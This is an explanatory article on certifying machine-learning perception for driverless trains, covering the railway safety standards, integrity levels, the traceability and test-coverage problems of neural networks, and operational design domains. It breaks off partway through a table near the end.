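# Certifying machine-learning perception in trains and other safety-critical transport

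## How a driverless train sees, and how railway equipment is judged safe

Perception is the part of an automated train that turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as "person on the track". Engineers build it mostly from neural networks, which learn their behaviour from example images instead of following rules written by a programmer. Railway approval, by contrast, developed around equipment whose every function an engineer can state in advance and then check. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), all at the train manufacturer Alstom, report in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that railways have so far applied artificial intelligence only to functions that safety does not depend on.

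### Metros, open lines and the grades of automation

*Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at the French railway safety authority EPSF, traces fully automatic metros back to the 1980s, to the Port Island Line in Kobe and the VAL in Lille. Those systems need special equipment on both the track and the train. The two exchange messages, so a metro receives permission to move by data link and does not need to detect signals visually. Tunnels, fences and platform doors keep people and objects off the rails.

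An open main line has level crossings, footpaths, deer, fallen trees and signals designed for human eyes. Railways want automation there so they can run more trains on the lines they already have. Boucault and colleagues describe a plan for autonomous trains to use existing track without modification, so the train itself has to read the signals and watch for obstacles. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, add that metros offer little help as a precedent because they run in a protected environment, and an open-line project can adopt only some of their safety objectives.

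The industry measures automation on a scale of Grades of Automation (GoA). Driving on sight, with no technical protection, ranks below GoA1.

| Grade | Who or what drives | Who or what watches the track | Staff on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver, with automatic train protection as a backstop | Driver | Driver |
| GoA2 | Automatic traction and braking; the driver can take over | Driver | Driver |
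| GoA3 | Automatic system | Automatic system | Attendant for doors and emergencies |
| GoA4 | Automatic system | Automatic system | None needed |

Automatic train protection is the equipment that brakes a train when it passes a stop signal or runs too fast. For perception, the big step is from GoA2 to GoA3. A GoA2 train accelerates and brakes by itself, but service rules still require the driver to look ahead for people, animals and objects, and for damaged overhead lines or signalling equipment. At GoA3, nobody sits at the front to do this.

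### From camera image to brake

A camera behind the train's windscreen takes pictures at regular intervals, and the computer receives each one as a grid of numbers, with one set of colour values per pixel. Perception software searches the grid for objects and works out what each one is, where it lies relative to the rails and how far away it is. It passes these results, with some measure of their uncertainty, to decision software, which also has the train's speed and position. The decision software then selects a reaction, such as braking or alerting a following train or the emergency services.

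The computing takes a fraction of a second, but braking takes much longer because steel wheels grip steel rails poorly. The train also cannot steer around an obstacle. A train travelling at 160 km/h that slows by one metre per second every second needs about 44 seconds and 990 metres to stop. At that distance, a person half a metre wide is about two pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 30-degree field of view. Designers can use longer lenses, add laser scanners or radar, or accept a lower speed.

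Boucault and colleagues use a simplified detector with six possible outputs to show which mistakes matter. The train continues as before if the output is "no obstacle" and applies the emergency brake if it is "human", "animal", "tree" or "rock". If the output is "smoke", the train accelerates to the maximum permitted speed, presumably to avoid stopping beside a fire. If the detector mistakes a person on the track for a tree, the train still brakes, but if it mistakes the person for smoke, the train speeds up. A score that counts each mistake as one wrong answer is therefore a poor measure of safety, which is why Boucault and colleagues argue that nobody can assess the detector without the rest of the train.

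### What training puts into a neural network

A neural network is a large amount of simple arithmetic in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a set of input numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the total through a fixed function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The first layer takes in the pixels, and each later layer takes in the outputs of the one before it. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is the network's output. Engineers choose the number of units, how they connect and the function f, but not the weights w or the constants b, which together make up the network's parameters.

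Training sets the network's parameters. In supervised learning, the usual method for image recognition, people first label a collection of images with the right answers. A training program then runs each image through the network, compares the result with the label and, if the two differ, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It goes through the whole collection many times. The number of parameters grows quickly with the size of a layer. A layer of 1,000 units that each take 1,000 inputs has a million weights.

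A rule in a conventional program might be "if the speed exceeds the limit by 5 km/h, apply the brake". An engineer can compare that line with the requirement it implements and notice that the figure should be 3. In a trained network, the engineer might find the number 0.0173 at one connection in the ninth layer. That number affects the network's output for people, rocks and shadows alike, and its effect depends on the other numbers around it. No requirement corresponds to it, and Thomas and Conrad, drawing on earlier work by Dmitriev and colleagues, call it practically impossible to trace parameter values back to specific detailed requirements. People call such a network a black box because an engineer can print out every parameter and still not know why the network mistook a bush for a child.

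Checking the program code is therefore not enough. Boucault and colleagues point out that a conventional algorithm will give the expected result if its rules are complete, programmers have coded them correctly and the computer executes them correctly. A network can meet all those conditions and still be wrong. Their example is a network that has to pick out light signals showing "proceed". The chosen type of network may be unable to separate those signals exactly from everything else. The training images may leave out situations that occur on the line. Training may also settle on passable parameters when better ones exist, since the procedure guarantees only a local optimum. They find it hard to imagine a formal demonstration of such a network's accuracy at present, and they assume that any safety demonstration will be partly statistical.

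### Hazards, random failures and systematic failures

Safety engineers start from the accident and work backwards. The International Electrotechnical Commission's signalling standard IEC 62425 (IEC, 2025) defines an accident as an unintended event, or series of events, that results in harm. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident. For an obstacle detector, the obvious hazard is a false negative, in which the detector outputs "no obstacle" while something is on the track. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), an analysis for GoA4 freight trains, sets a maximum rate for this event. False alarms are less dangerous but not harmless, and Thomas and Conrad include avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the safety goals.

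Railways have traditionally handled failure by making equipment fail-safe, meaning that it enters or stays in a safe state when something breaks. The safe state is usually a standstill, so a broken wire in a signal circuit should turn the signal red. This approach is poorly suited to false negatives, because the camera and computer are working and the network's output looks normal, so nothing triggers a stop.

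Failures come in two sorts. A random failure results from wear, corrosion or similar processes; nobody can say when a particular relay will fail, but records of many relays give a dependable rate. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or, for a network, training. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a glossary entry from the ISO report ISO/TR 12489, puts the contrast in terms of probability: once certain conditions hold, a systematic failure occurs with probability 1. CENELEC's *EN 50716* (2023), the European standard for railway software, classes every software fault as systematic. (CENELEC is the European committee for electrotechnical standards.)

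The failures of a trained network with frozen parameters are systematic, because the same image always produces the same output. If the network misses a person in a yellow raincoat in front of a yellow field, it will miss that person whenever the same image recurs, on every train that uses the same parameters. A second copy of the network on the same camera will miss the person too. Chance affects how often such scenes occur on the railway. An hourly rate of missed obstacles therefore depends on both the network and the line, and it may not hold on another line.

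### Integrity levels and hazard rates

The tolerable hazard rate is the highest rate of a dangerous event, per hour of operation, that the railway accepts for a system. *Railway applications*, a CENELEC report on allocating safety requirements, describes how engineers use this rate to set requirements for individual pieces of equipment. They divide the rate for each hazard among the functions that could cause it, then use a standard table to convert each function's share into a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Recent standards call that share the tolerable functional failure rate, though many papers use "tolerable hazard rate" for both.

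Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give the bands below for SIL 1 to SIL 4. *A new modeling approach to the safety evaluation* (2013) cites the same SIL 4 band directly from EN 50129, the standard for signalling electronics. The bottom row follows IEC's definition of basic integrity, the grade below SIL 1. The right-hand column converts the rates into years of continuous operation.

| Level | Tolerable rate per hour and per function | Average time between dangerous failures |
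|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to under 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 114 years |
| Basic integrity | 10⁻⁵ or higher | about 11 years or less |

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe SIL 4 as one failure in 100,000 years, which is accurate only near the strict end of the range of failure rates that SIL 4 covers. In their examples from the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking (the equipment that prevents conflicting routes) and speed-profile control are SIL 4 functions, and vehicle door management is SIL 3.

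These spans of years become much shorter across a fleet. A thousand trains that each run 5,000 hours a year accumulate five million hours annually. At 10⁻⁸ per hour, a function on those trains would fail dangerously once in 20 years. At 10⁻⁶, the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, it would do so five times a year.

*Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (2019), a railway signal engineers' conference paper, calls the relation between SIL and failure rate equivocal. In the standards, SIL concerns systematic failures, which are treated as impossible to quantify, yet the same standards contain tables that set failure rates beside SILs. In practice, engineers calculate the rate of random hardware failures, and against systematic failures they apply development and checking methods that get stricter as the level rises. CENELEC concedes in EN 50716 that there is no known way to prove a reasonably complex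 piece of safety software free of faults, so it prescribes techniques instead. For software, SIL 1 and SIL 2 require the same techniques, as do SIL 3 and SIL 4. A software SIL is therefore a record of how people made and checked the software, not a measured failure rate.

### The standards, the safety case and the assessor

Three European standards contain most of the rules for judging railway equipment safe. EN 50126 governs a railway system's life cycle and the management of its risks. Its international version, IEC 62278-1, divides the life cycle into twelve phases, from concept to decommissioning (IEC, 2025). EN 50129 governs the evidence, chiefly the safety case, that a supplier must present before a railway accepts safety-related signalling electronics. EN 50716 governs the development, deployment and maintenance of signalling and on-board software, and replaces EN 50128 and EN 50657.

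None of these standards was written with driverless main-line trains in mind. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* noted in 2023 that the EN 5012x family did not yet consider GoA3 or GoA4, and Thomas and Conrad found that EN 50716 mentions artificial intelligence but gives no guidance on how to certify it. The foreword to CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026), a new edition published in May, lists significant changes to qualification tests, tools, cybersecurity, insulation and basic integrity, but none concerning driverless operation or machine learning. The 2018 edition it replaces can stay in force nationally until 31 May 2029.

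A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under EN 50129, it must show that quality and safety were managed soundly and that the design is technically safe. Suppliers can write a safety case for a generic product or a generic type of application and reuse it across projects, including in other countries, where national bodies can accept each other's approvals. Each installation still needs its own safety case.

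Someone other than the designers then has to judge the evidence. For software at SIL 1 and above, CENELEC requires the supplier or the customer to appoint an assessor, who decides whether the software meets its requirements and suits its purpose. The assessor may work for the supplier but must be organisationally independent of the project team. The software standard does not require an assessor at basic integrity.

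Another body, the safety authority, gives a train permission to run. Boucault and colleagues, who work at one, explain that European law requires it to make sure a new subsystem does not make the railway less safe overall. They add that an authority authorises whole vehicles or whole fixed installations. It will never authorise a neural network by itself, so the supplier of an obstacle detector has to show how the network's errors affect the train that carries it.

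## What the railway software standard demands, and why a trained network does not fit

Under EN 50716, engineers derive software requirements from what the whole system must do, design components to meet them, write the code, and check each step against the one before. CENELEC set 30 October 2026 as the deadline for withdrawing national standards that conflict with it, including those based on its predecessor, EN 50128. Suppliers can still reuse software they developed under the older standard.

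EN 50716 advises against machine learning in one line of a list of techniques. Its ordinary rules on tracing, testing and reviewing software are a harder obstacle for a perception network. These rules do not mention machine learning, but they depend on an engineer being able to read the software and see why it behaves as it does.

### What "not recommended" means

An annex to EN 50716 contains tables of techniques that suppliers choose from to build and check their software. Each technique has one of five marks at each integrity level: mandatory (M), highly recommended (HR), recommended (R), no recommendation either way (a dash) or not recommended (NR). Table A.3, on software architecture, lists 19 techniques. The thirteenth, "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", is marked with a dash at basic integrity and NR from SIL 1 to SIL 4.

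EN 50716 marks artificial intelligence as NR from SIL 1 upwards, but does not ban it. A supplier may use an NR technique if it records its reasons in the software quality assurance plan, or in a document to which the plan refers. A supplier that leaves out an HR technique must record its reasons in the same way. Despite this wording, people often say that the railway standards forbid AI. *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* (Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, 2022) repeats a version of this claim from Erskine and colleagues, in which the standards expressly forbid AI-based components above SIL 1.

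Backward recovery, which returns a program to an earlier saved state after a fault, has the same marks as machine learning, and so do forward recovery and dynamic reconfiguration.

Haxthausen and colleagues were writing about EN 50128, whose entry was narrower. It was headed "Artificial Intelligence – Fault Correction" and covered using artificial intelligence to predict and correct faults in a running system. A network that detects people in camera images does something different. CENELEC widened the entry in 2023 to cover artificial intelligence and machine learning in general, so the current text better supports the claim that the standard discourages such networks.

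In practice, the supplier has to convince the assessor. For each level, CENELEC lists approved combinations of techniques, and an assessor must accept any of these and check only that the supplier has applied it correctly. One combination for SIL 3 and SIL 4 consists of defensive programming (code that checks for abnormal values), error-detecting codes, fully defined interfaces, a structured design method and one further technique from a short list. None of the approved combinations includes machine learning. If a supplier justifies some other set of techniques, the assessor "may find this acceptable", so the supplier of a SIL 2 obstacle detector cannot be sure of acceptance before it has spent the money.

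Haxthausen and colleagues argue that, even without the NR mark, the lack of guidance on machine learning would prevent certification of autonomous train control under the railway standards. They add that deleting the exclusions would not be enough, because safety would then also depend on whether the training data were complete and unbiased. So although EN 50716 does not forbid machine learning, a supplier today is in nearly the same position as if it did.

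The marks for some ordinary techniques show where the greater difficulty lies.

| Technique | Basic integrity | SIL 1 and SIL 2 | SIL 3 and SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | – | NR | NR |
| Traceability | R | HR | M |
| Running and testing each component | HR | HR | M |
| Static analysis of each component | – | HR | HR |
| Measuring how much code the tests cover | – | HR | HR |

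A written justification can permit using a technique marked NR, but CENELEC provides no such exception for omitting one marked M. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the traceability row is therefore a bigger obstacle than the machine-learning row for a network that nobody can trace to its requirements.

### Four problems that CENELEC leaves open

EN 50716 has an annex section on machine learning. It is informative, so suppliers do not have to follow it, but it explains CENELEC's caution. Much of the work on a network is conventional software engineering. Programmers write the code that performs the network's arithmetic and the code that trains it, and if the function has a SIL, they have to develop both to that level. The same is likely to apply to the software of the computer that runs the network. CENELEC expects existing methods to remain necessary, with additions for the training process and the software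 it produces.

CENELEC describes four challenges and says that nobody can yet be confident of solving them with existing techniques or those under development.

The training data must be sufficiently complete and accurate. Engineers use machine learning when they cannot write the full requirements as logical rules, so the training examples have to stand in for the missing requirements. There must be enough examples to make it "sufficiently unlikely" that the train will meet a situation the data do not represent. CENELEC gives no number for "sufficiently unlikely" and no method for calculating one.

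Engineers must also verify the trained software, although they cannot analyse its structure. They do not know how much of its behaviour their tests have covered, and they cannot make up for what the tests missed with static analysis, which examines a program without running it.

Validation is difficult because the network is useful mainly for generalising to cases nobody specified. Suppose a network finds every person in 10,000 test images. It may have learned to recognise people, or only upright shapes between two rails. If everyone in those images is standing, both would give the same results, but a network that recognises only upright shapes would miss a person lying on the track. There is no complete description of the intended function to compare with what the network learned.

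The remaining challenge is that a network learns statistical correlations between images and answers, but not what causes what. CENELEC links this to adversarial attacks, in which a small change to an image can completely change how the network classifies an object.

These are obstacles to any use of machine learning in safety functions. Applying three of the standard's ordinary demands (traceability, coverage and verification) to a perception system shows how these obstacles affect a particular approval. This three-part division comes from *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022), and Thomas and Conrad apply it to trains.

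### Tracing a requirement down to the code

Traceability is the degree to which engineers can relate one product of development to another, such as a requirement to the code that fulfils it. Its purpose in EN 50716 is to show that the software meets every requirement and that nobody has introduced "untraceable material".

Suppose a train's doors must stay locked above 3 km/h. The supplier numbers this requirement R-41. The architecture document assigns R-41 to a door-release component, whose design specifies comparing the measured speed with 3 km/h. One line of code makes the comparison, and tests at 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 km/h are labelled R-41. An assessor can trace R-41 down to that line and its tests, or start from any line and trace upwards to find code that serves no requirement.

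Now suppose requirement R-42 is that the train must detect a person lying between the rails at 300 metres. The supplier can trace R-42 to the camera's resolution, the perception component and the code that does the network's arithmetic. But an engineer cannot trace it to any particular group of the network's millions of parameters, because the same parameters affect the output for people, deer and shadows.

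If a supplier cannot adequately trace some part of the requirements, design or implementation, EN 50716 requires it to demonstrate that this part has no bearing on the safety or integrity of the system. A supplier might be able to demonstrate this for a leftover diagnostic routine, but not for the parameters of an obstacle detector, because they determine whether the detector finds a person.

A network's parameters could be classed as "application data", for which EN 50716 has separate rules, but engineers could not check them one by one as they can existing application data. Railways already use such data to configure programs for each site or vehicle. An interlocking program, for example, contains general signalling logic, and a data file describes the signals and points at one station. A network also consists of a fixed program and a file of numbers. But if the station file places a signal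 at kilometre 12.4, an engineer can check the position on site, whereas nobody knows what value an individual network parameter should have.

Dmitriev and colleagues considered the same idea for aircraft and rejected it. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, allows separate parameter files but requires developers to verify all program behaviour that results from a file's contents. They judged such verification practical for small, simple sets of parameters but impossible for a large network.

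Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained network as a very detailed requirement, which programmers then turn into code. The code is easy to trace to the network because it only carries out the network's arithmetic. The gap in traceability now lies between the network and the original requirement to recognise something. This is enough for aircraft software at Level D, the lowest level with a safety effect, because DO-178C sets no objectives for such detailed requirements at that level. They conclude that a network can meet every applicable Level D objective. The result does not carry over to more critical levels, where DO-178C does set objectives for detailed requirements.

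Engineers can extend traceability somewhat by linking the training data to requirements. For the aviation case study *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), the developers built DataTrace, a tool that links items in a dataset to the data requirements they serve. It produces a matrix of these links and a chart of how many items cover each requirement. The developers reviewed the matrix by sampling. A railway supplier could use the same method to show an assessor which images represent people lying on the track. Thomas and Conrad would go further and divide the operating conditions into small classes that engineers can check one by one. With either method, the assessor can see what went into training but still cannot trace that data to particular parameters.

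### Why one image can cover the code

To decide whether they have tested enough, testers first check that every requirement has a test. They then measure which parts of the code those tests have run, which is called structural coverage. If some code has not run, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the program contains code it should not.

EN 50716 lists five criteria for it.

| Criterion | What the tests have to do | Basic integrity | SIL 1 and SIL 2 | SIL 3 and SIL 4 |
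|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Run every statement | R | HR | HR |
| Branch | Take every decision both ways | – | R | HR |
| Compound condition | Exercise each condition in decisions that combine several | – | R | HR |
| Data flow | Follow values from where the code writes them to where it reads them | – | R | HR |
| Path | Run every possible route through the code | – | R | HR |

From SIL 1 upwards, the supplier must quantify its test coverage. For individual components at SIL 3 and SIL 4, it should measure branch coverage together with either compound-condition or data-flow coverage, or else measure path coverage.

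A toy network shows what happens to these criteria. It receives two numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white): the brightness of a patch of track and the brightness of the ballast around it. Its task is to report an obstacle when the patch is clearly lighter or darker than the ballast. Unit 1 computes patch minus ballast, and unit 2 computes ballast minus patch. Both use the ReLU function, which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. An output unit adds the two results, each with a weight of 1, to give a score. The whole program is short:

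```
for each layer:
    for each unit in the layer:
        total = constant of the unit
        for each input to the unit:
            total = total + weight * input
        if total > 0:
            output = total
        else:
            output = 0
if score > 0.2:
    report "obstacle"
else:
    report "clear"
```

Suppose the training images contained no dark objects, and training left the weight between unit 2 and the output at 0 instead of 1. The last two columns below compare the correct network with the faulty one.

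| Image | Patch | Ballast | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Correct score | Faulty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a pale coat | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Clear, dry track | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Person in a dark coat | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Clear, damp track | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The pale-coat image alone executes every statement except the one that reports "clear". It gives unit 1 a positive total and unit 2 a negative one, so it exercises both branches of the ReLU decision. Adding the dry-track image completes statement and branch coverage. Compound-condition coverage is also complete, because no decision in the program combines several conditions. These two images therefore meet one of the coverage options for SIL 4. The faulty network gives the right answer for both, but it will not detect a person in a dark coat.

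Testing would probably expose the same mistake in a conventional program. A programmer would write one line for patches lighter than the ballast and another for darker ones. The pale coat and the dry track are both lighter, so they would never run the line for darker patches. The tester would see this in the coverage report, add a dark object and find the error. In the network, light and dark objects pass through the same lines of code, and the difference between them lies in the weights.

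Path coverage can be more demanding, depending on how the programmer writes the ReLU function. With an "if" as above, 100 units can produce up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) paths, one for each combination of positive and non-positive totals. If the programmer instead uses an instruction that returns the larger of zero and the total, the program gives the same answer for every image, but the units no longer contain decisions and only two paths remain, one ending in "obstacle" and one in "clear".

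The effect also occurs outside toy examples. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment by Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana, the developers of the testing tool DeepXplore, in which one randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network can meet the coverage objectives of DO-178C, but that meeting them provides little information about the network. Thomas and Conrad reach the same conclusion for the railway standard.

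### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed measuring test coverage by counting the network's units, or neurons, instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. A supplier could use this measure under EN 50716, which allows other coverage criteria if the supplier can justify them.

With a threshold of zero, neuron coverage reveals the gap in the toy example. The pale coat and the dry track activate unit 1 but not unit 2, so the tests cover only half of the first layer. If the tester adds the dark coat, coverage of that layer rises to 100% and the fault appears. If the tester adds the damp track instead, it also activates unit 2 and coverage again rises to 100%, but the fault stays hidden because the faulty network correctly outputs "clear" for that input.

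A supplier would therefore need evidence that tests with higher neuron coverage tend to find more faults in real networks. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by generating test inputs with a reward for raising coverage. The inputs that achieved higher coverage revealed fewer defects and looked less natural. Thomas and Conrad, citing Dong and colleagues (2020) and Wang and colleagues (2024), report that there is no universally accepted way to assess the structural coverage of a machine-learning component. On this evidence, a supplier could report neuron coverage to indicate which units its tests had not activated, but it would struggle to justify the figure to an assessor as a replacement for code coverage.

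### Reviewing something nobody can read

Verification under EN 50716 means examining the output of each development phase and judging from evidence whether it is complete, correct and consistent. Some of this evidence comes from tests, and much of the rest comes from people reading the documents and code. CENELEC therefore requires source code to be "readable, understandable and testable". Source code here includes models that a tool turns into the executable program, so a supplier could not easily avoid this requirement by calling its network a model instead of code.

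In a code walkthrough, reviewers choose a few inputs and follow them through the program's logic by hand. A layer with a million weights requires a million multiplications for each image, which would take a reviewer more than 11 days at one per second. The reviewer would only reproduce numbers that the computer can print immediately, and would still not know whether the weights were right.

Static analysis is fast, but it checks the program's code, not the weights that determine what the network does. Control-flow analysis looks for unreachable or badly structured code. Data-flow analysis looks for mistakes such as reading a variable before giving it a value. The short program above would pass both, and the results would be the same if someone replaced every weight with a random number.

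Testing is also weaker without readable code. In the door example, three tests around 3 km/h are persuasive because an engineer can see that the program makes a single comparison. If the doors stay locked at 3.1 km/h, they will stay locked at 50 km/h. An equivalence class is a range of inputs that a program treats the same way, and EN 50716 highly recommends testing by such classes from SIL 1 upwards. With a network, nobody can see where the classes begin and end, so correct answers for a person at 200 metres and at 300 metres do not guarantee a correct answer at 250 metres.

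For components at SIL 3 and SIL 4, CENELEC's approved combinations of checks are testing, code coverage and either static analysis or formal proof. A trained network can get perfect results on code coverage and static analysis however badly it detects obstacles. Evidence that it detects them well therefore has to come from testing and from whatever engineers can prove mathematically about the network.

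Dmitriev and colleagues argue that running a network on test data can serve most of the verification objectives that simulating a design model serves in model-based development. The developers then have to verify that the test data are correct and complete. Testing does not restore traceability or make code coverage meaningful, so developers must rely on the test images for assurance that readable code and human review used to provide. If the images include no people in dark coats, no later step in the process is likely to reveal the omission.

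### The 2026 draft amendment

A draft CENELEC amendment to EN 50716 covers artificial intelligence but would not remove these obstacles. The draft, prA1, appeared in April 2026, and CENELEC's national members had until 26 June to comment. It would change the clauses on support tools and architecture, the annex of techniques and the section on machine learning. According to its foreword, it introduces no new technical requirements and mainly provides guidance, including on generative AI.

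The Estonian standards body's entry for prA1 gives the reasons. Users of the standard had misunderstood its provisions on artificial intelligence, and the working group wanted to correct this without changing the basic requirements. It considered standards for verifying machine learning in safety-critical fields too immature to adopt in EN 50716 or to justify less restrictive provisions. It also planned to state explicitly that Table A.3 is primarily for the architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools, and to give examples of uses that do not affect safety.

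The amendment can help programmers without helping the supplier of an obstacle detector, because the standard treats tools differently from components. If an engineer uses a generative AI tool to write the door-release code, the result is a few lines that a colleague can read, trace to R-41 and test at 3.1 km/h. When a tool replaces manual work, EN 50716 already allows suppliers to check its output with the same steps they would use for the manual work. But a perception network runs on the train as part of the system, so it counts as software, not as a support tool.

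The program that trains the network counts as a tool because its output goes into the executable software. From SIL 1 upwards, the supplier needs evidence that such a tool's output matches its specification, or that some other measure detects the errors. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, has a specification that makes this possible. But a training program can work correctly and still produce a network that fails to detect people in dark coats.

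The amendment is not yet part of the standard. The Estonian entry lists it as a draft, and the German standards institute DIN lists a project that began on 16 April 2026 and has no published result. If CENELEC adopts the amendment in its present form, the NR mark will still apply to machine learning in safety-related functions.

The new edition of EN 50129 offers no alternative route. Its introduction, scope and headings do not mention artificial intelligence or machine learning, and it refers suppliers to EN 50716 for systems that include software.

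## Stating the task through operating conditions and data

A supplier could open its requirements for an obstacle detector with "the train shall detect every dangerous object on the track". An engineer can't test this without first deciding what counts as dangerous. A plastic bag between the rails is harmless, but a concrete block of the same size and colour is not. A person standing a metre from the track is normal at a station but alarming on an embankment. Thomas and Conrad narrow the goal to potentially dangerous objects in the space a train needs around the track, plus people close enough for the passing train's suction to reach them. This defines where the detector has to look, but not which objects are potentially dangerous.

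A list of objects does not fully define the task either. One that contains people, deer, trees, rocks and cars would still omit a sofa left on a level crossing. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, note that explicit lists are easy to understand but incomplete, and that an object nobody thought of during development may cause errors later. Even for a listed object such as a person, nobody can write down which grids of pixel values show one. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) gives this difficulty as one reason why mathematical proof is so hard for networks that work on camera images.

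Engineers therefore collect images, and people label them. The labellers make the decisions that the requirement left open. If they never mark plastic bags, bags count as harmless. If they mark only the people who are walking on embankments, the task no longer includes people who are sitting there, and no document records the change. Thomas and Conrad warn that a task defined this way can be ambiguous, biased and incomplete.

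The conditions in which the detector must work are easier to describe. Engineers specify them in the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the routes, speeds, weather, light and objects they design the system for.

### An ODD for a regional line

The idea comes from road vehicles, where the standard ISO 34503 provides a common structure. *A Framework to Define Operational Design Domains for Automated Train Operations* (Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon, 2024) adapts that structure to railways. It keeps the road standard's classes for rain, snow and light, adds items such as track gauge, hail and train control systems, and introduces a fourth main heading for operational tasks. The table below applies the paper's headings and numerical classes to an invented single-track regional line.

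| Heading | Attribute | Entry for the example line |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Track | Single track, standard gauge, ballast, curves and slopes |
| Scenery | Rail colour | Bare or rusty steel; no white-painted rails |
| Scenery | Structures | Two stations, three gated level crossings, one bridge, no tunnels |
| Environment | Rain | Light and moderate, up to 7.6 mm per hour |
| Environment | Snowfall | Light, with visibility above 1 km |
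| Environment | Light | Day (above 2,000 lux) and twilight; no night running (below 1 lux) |
| Environment | Temperature | −10 to 35 °C |
| Dynamic elements | Others | People, animals, road vehicles at the crossings |
| Dynamic elements | Own train | One railcar, at most 80 km/h |
| Operational conditions | Tasks | Driving and station stops; no shunting |

Some rows cover small details that can affect the sensors' ability to detect the track. For example, railways paint some rails white to keep them cool, and a network that finds the track by its dark rails may fail to find it there. The speed row has the largest effect. At 80 km/h, a train braking at 1 m/s² needs about 250 metres to stop, so the detector has to work at that distance in every condition the other rows allow. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon consider on-board perception usable only where trains run on sight, or in particular situations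 such as entering a station, because braking distances elsewhere are too long for the sensors.

An ODD also covers much that it does not list. In Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon's scheme, an ODD that names a zone includes everything that belongs to that zone except what the engineers exclude. The entry "two stations" therefore covers platform edges, roofs, lamp posts and crowds.

ISO 34503 distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the set of real conditions the vehicle may meet. The example railcar's ODD excludes night and heavy snow, but the line sometimes gets heavy snow, and in December it is dark before the evening trains have finished. In either condition the railcar is outside its ODD and must stop or hand over to a person. The exclusions leave the supplier with less to demonstrate, but the railway gets a train that cannot run its winter timetable without a driver.

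DIN's *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (2025), or DIN DKE SPEC 99004, adds a procedure for developing the ODD to such a list of attributes. It came out of safe.trAIn, a German research project on driverless regional trains. Its eleven phases run from planning and the operational concept through risk analysis and validation to monitoring in service. Several have the same names as phases in EN 50126, so a supplier can develop the ODD alongside the rest of the system. The design phase has separate steps for balancing the data across the ODD and for planning tests, monitoring and deployment. Obstacle detection is one of three worked use cases.

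Lefebvre Renard and colleagues follow SPEC 99004 in an example where the camera photographs a single part. Their experts accepted images in which the part is rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted by up to 5 millimetres, and set limits on brightness. A program can check each image against these limits, but "woodland beside the track" has no such limits. SPEC 99004 is a German specification, not a European standard. According to DIN's project page *Safe.trAIn*, DIN planned to present it to CENELEC's railway committee.

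### Micro-ODDs

An ODD specifies where the detector must work but not how many images the supplier needs from each part of that domain. Schleiß, Hagiwara and colleagues (2022) address this in *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception*. They start from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle and break it down into numerical performance targets for each learned component. They then divide the possible inputs into small classes, called micro-ODDs, along the dimensions of the ODD. Since nobody can test everything, they allocate more testing to the higher-risk classes. They also relate the coverage of the tests and the confidence in their results to safety integrity levels.

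Under requirement R-42, the train must detect a person lying between the rails at 300 metres. One micro-ODD for this requirement might be R-42.17, which covers a person lying 200 to 300 metres away, in twilight and light rain, on straight track in woodland. For this class, the supplier sets a minimum number of training images, a minimum number of separate test images and a maximum miss rate. An assessor can then ask for the images and score for R-42.17.

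This restores part of the missing traceability, because the requirement is now linked to identifiable images and a test result. Thomas and Conrad expect that a component developed this way, with further checks on the data, might match basic integrity or perhaps the first safety integrity level. They do not present a component that has achieved either level.

The number of classes is the difficulty. Suppose a supplier describes scenes containing a person with only five attributes, each with four values:

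- **Light:** day, twilight, night, low sun
- **Weather:** dry, rain, snow, fog
- **Distance:** under 100 m, 100–200 m, 200–300 m, 300–400 m
- **Posture:** upright, sitting, lying, partly hidden
- **Surroundings:** open land, woodland, station, tunnel mouth

That makes 4⁵ = 1,024 classes. Suppose also that the first value of each attribute occurs in 70% of images and the other three in 10% each, and that the attributes vary independently. The supplier collects 10,000 images. The table groups the classes by how many of their five values are uncommon.

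| Uncommon values | Number of classes | Expected images in each class |
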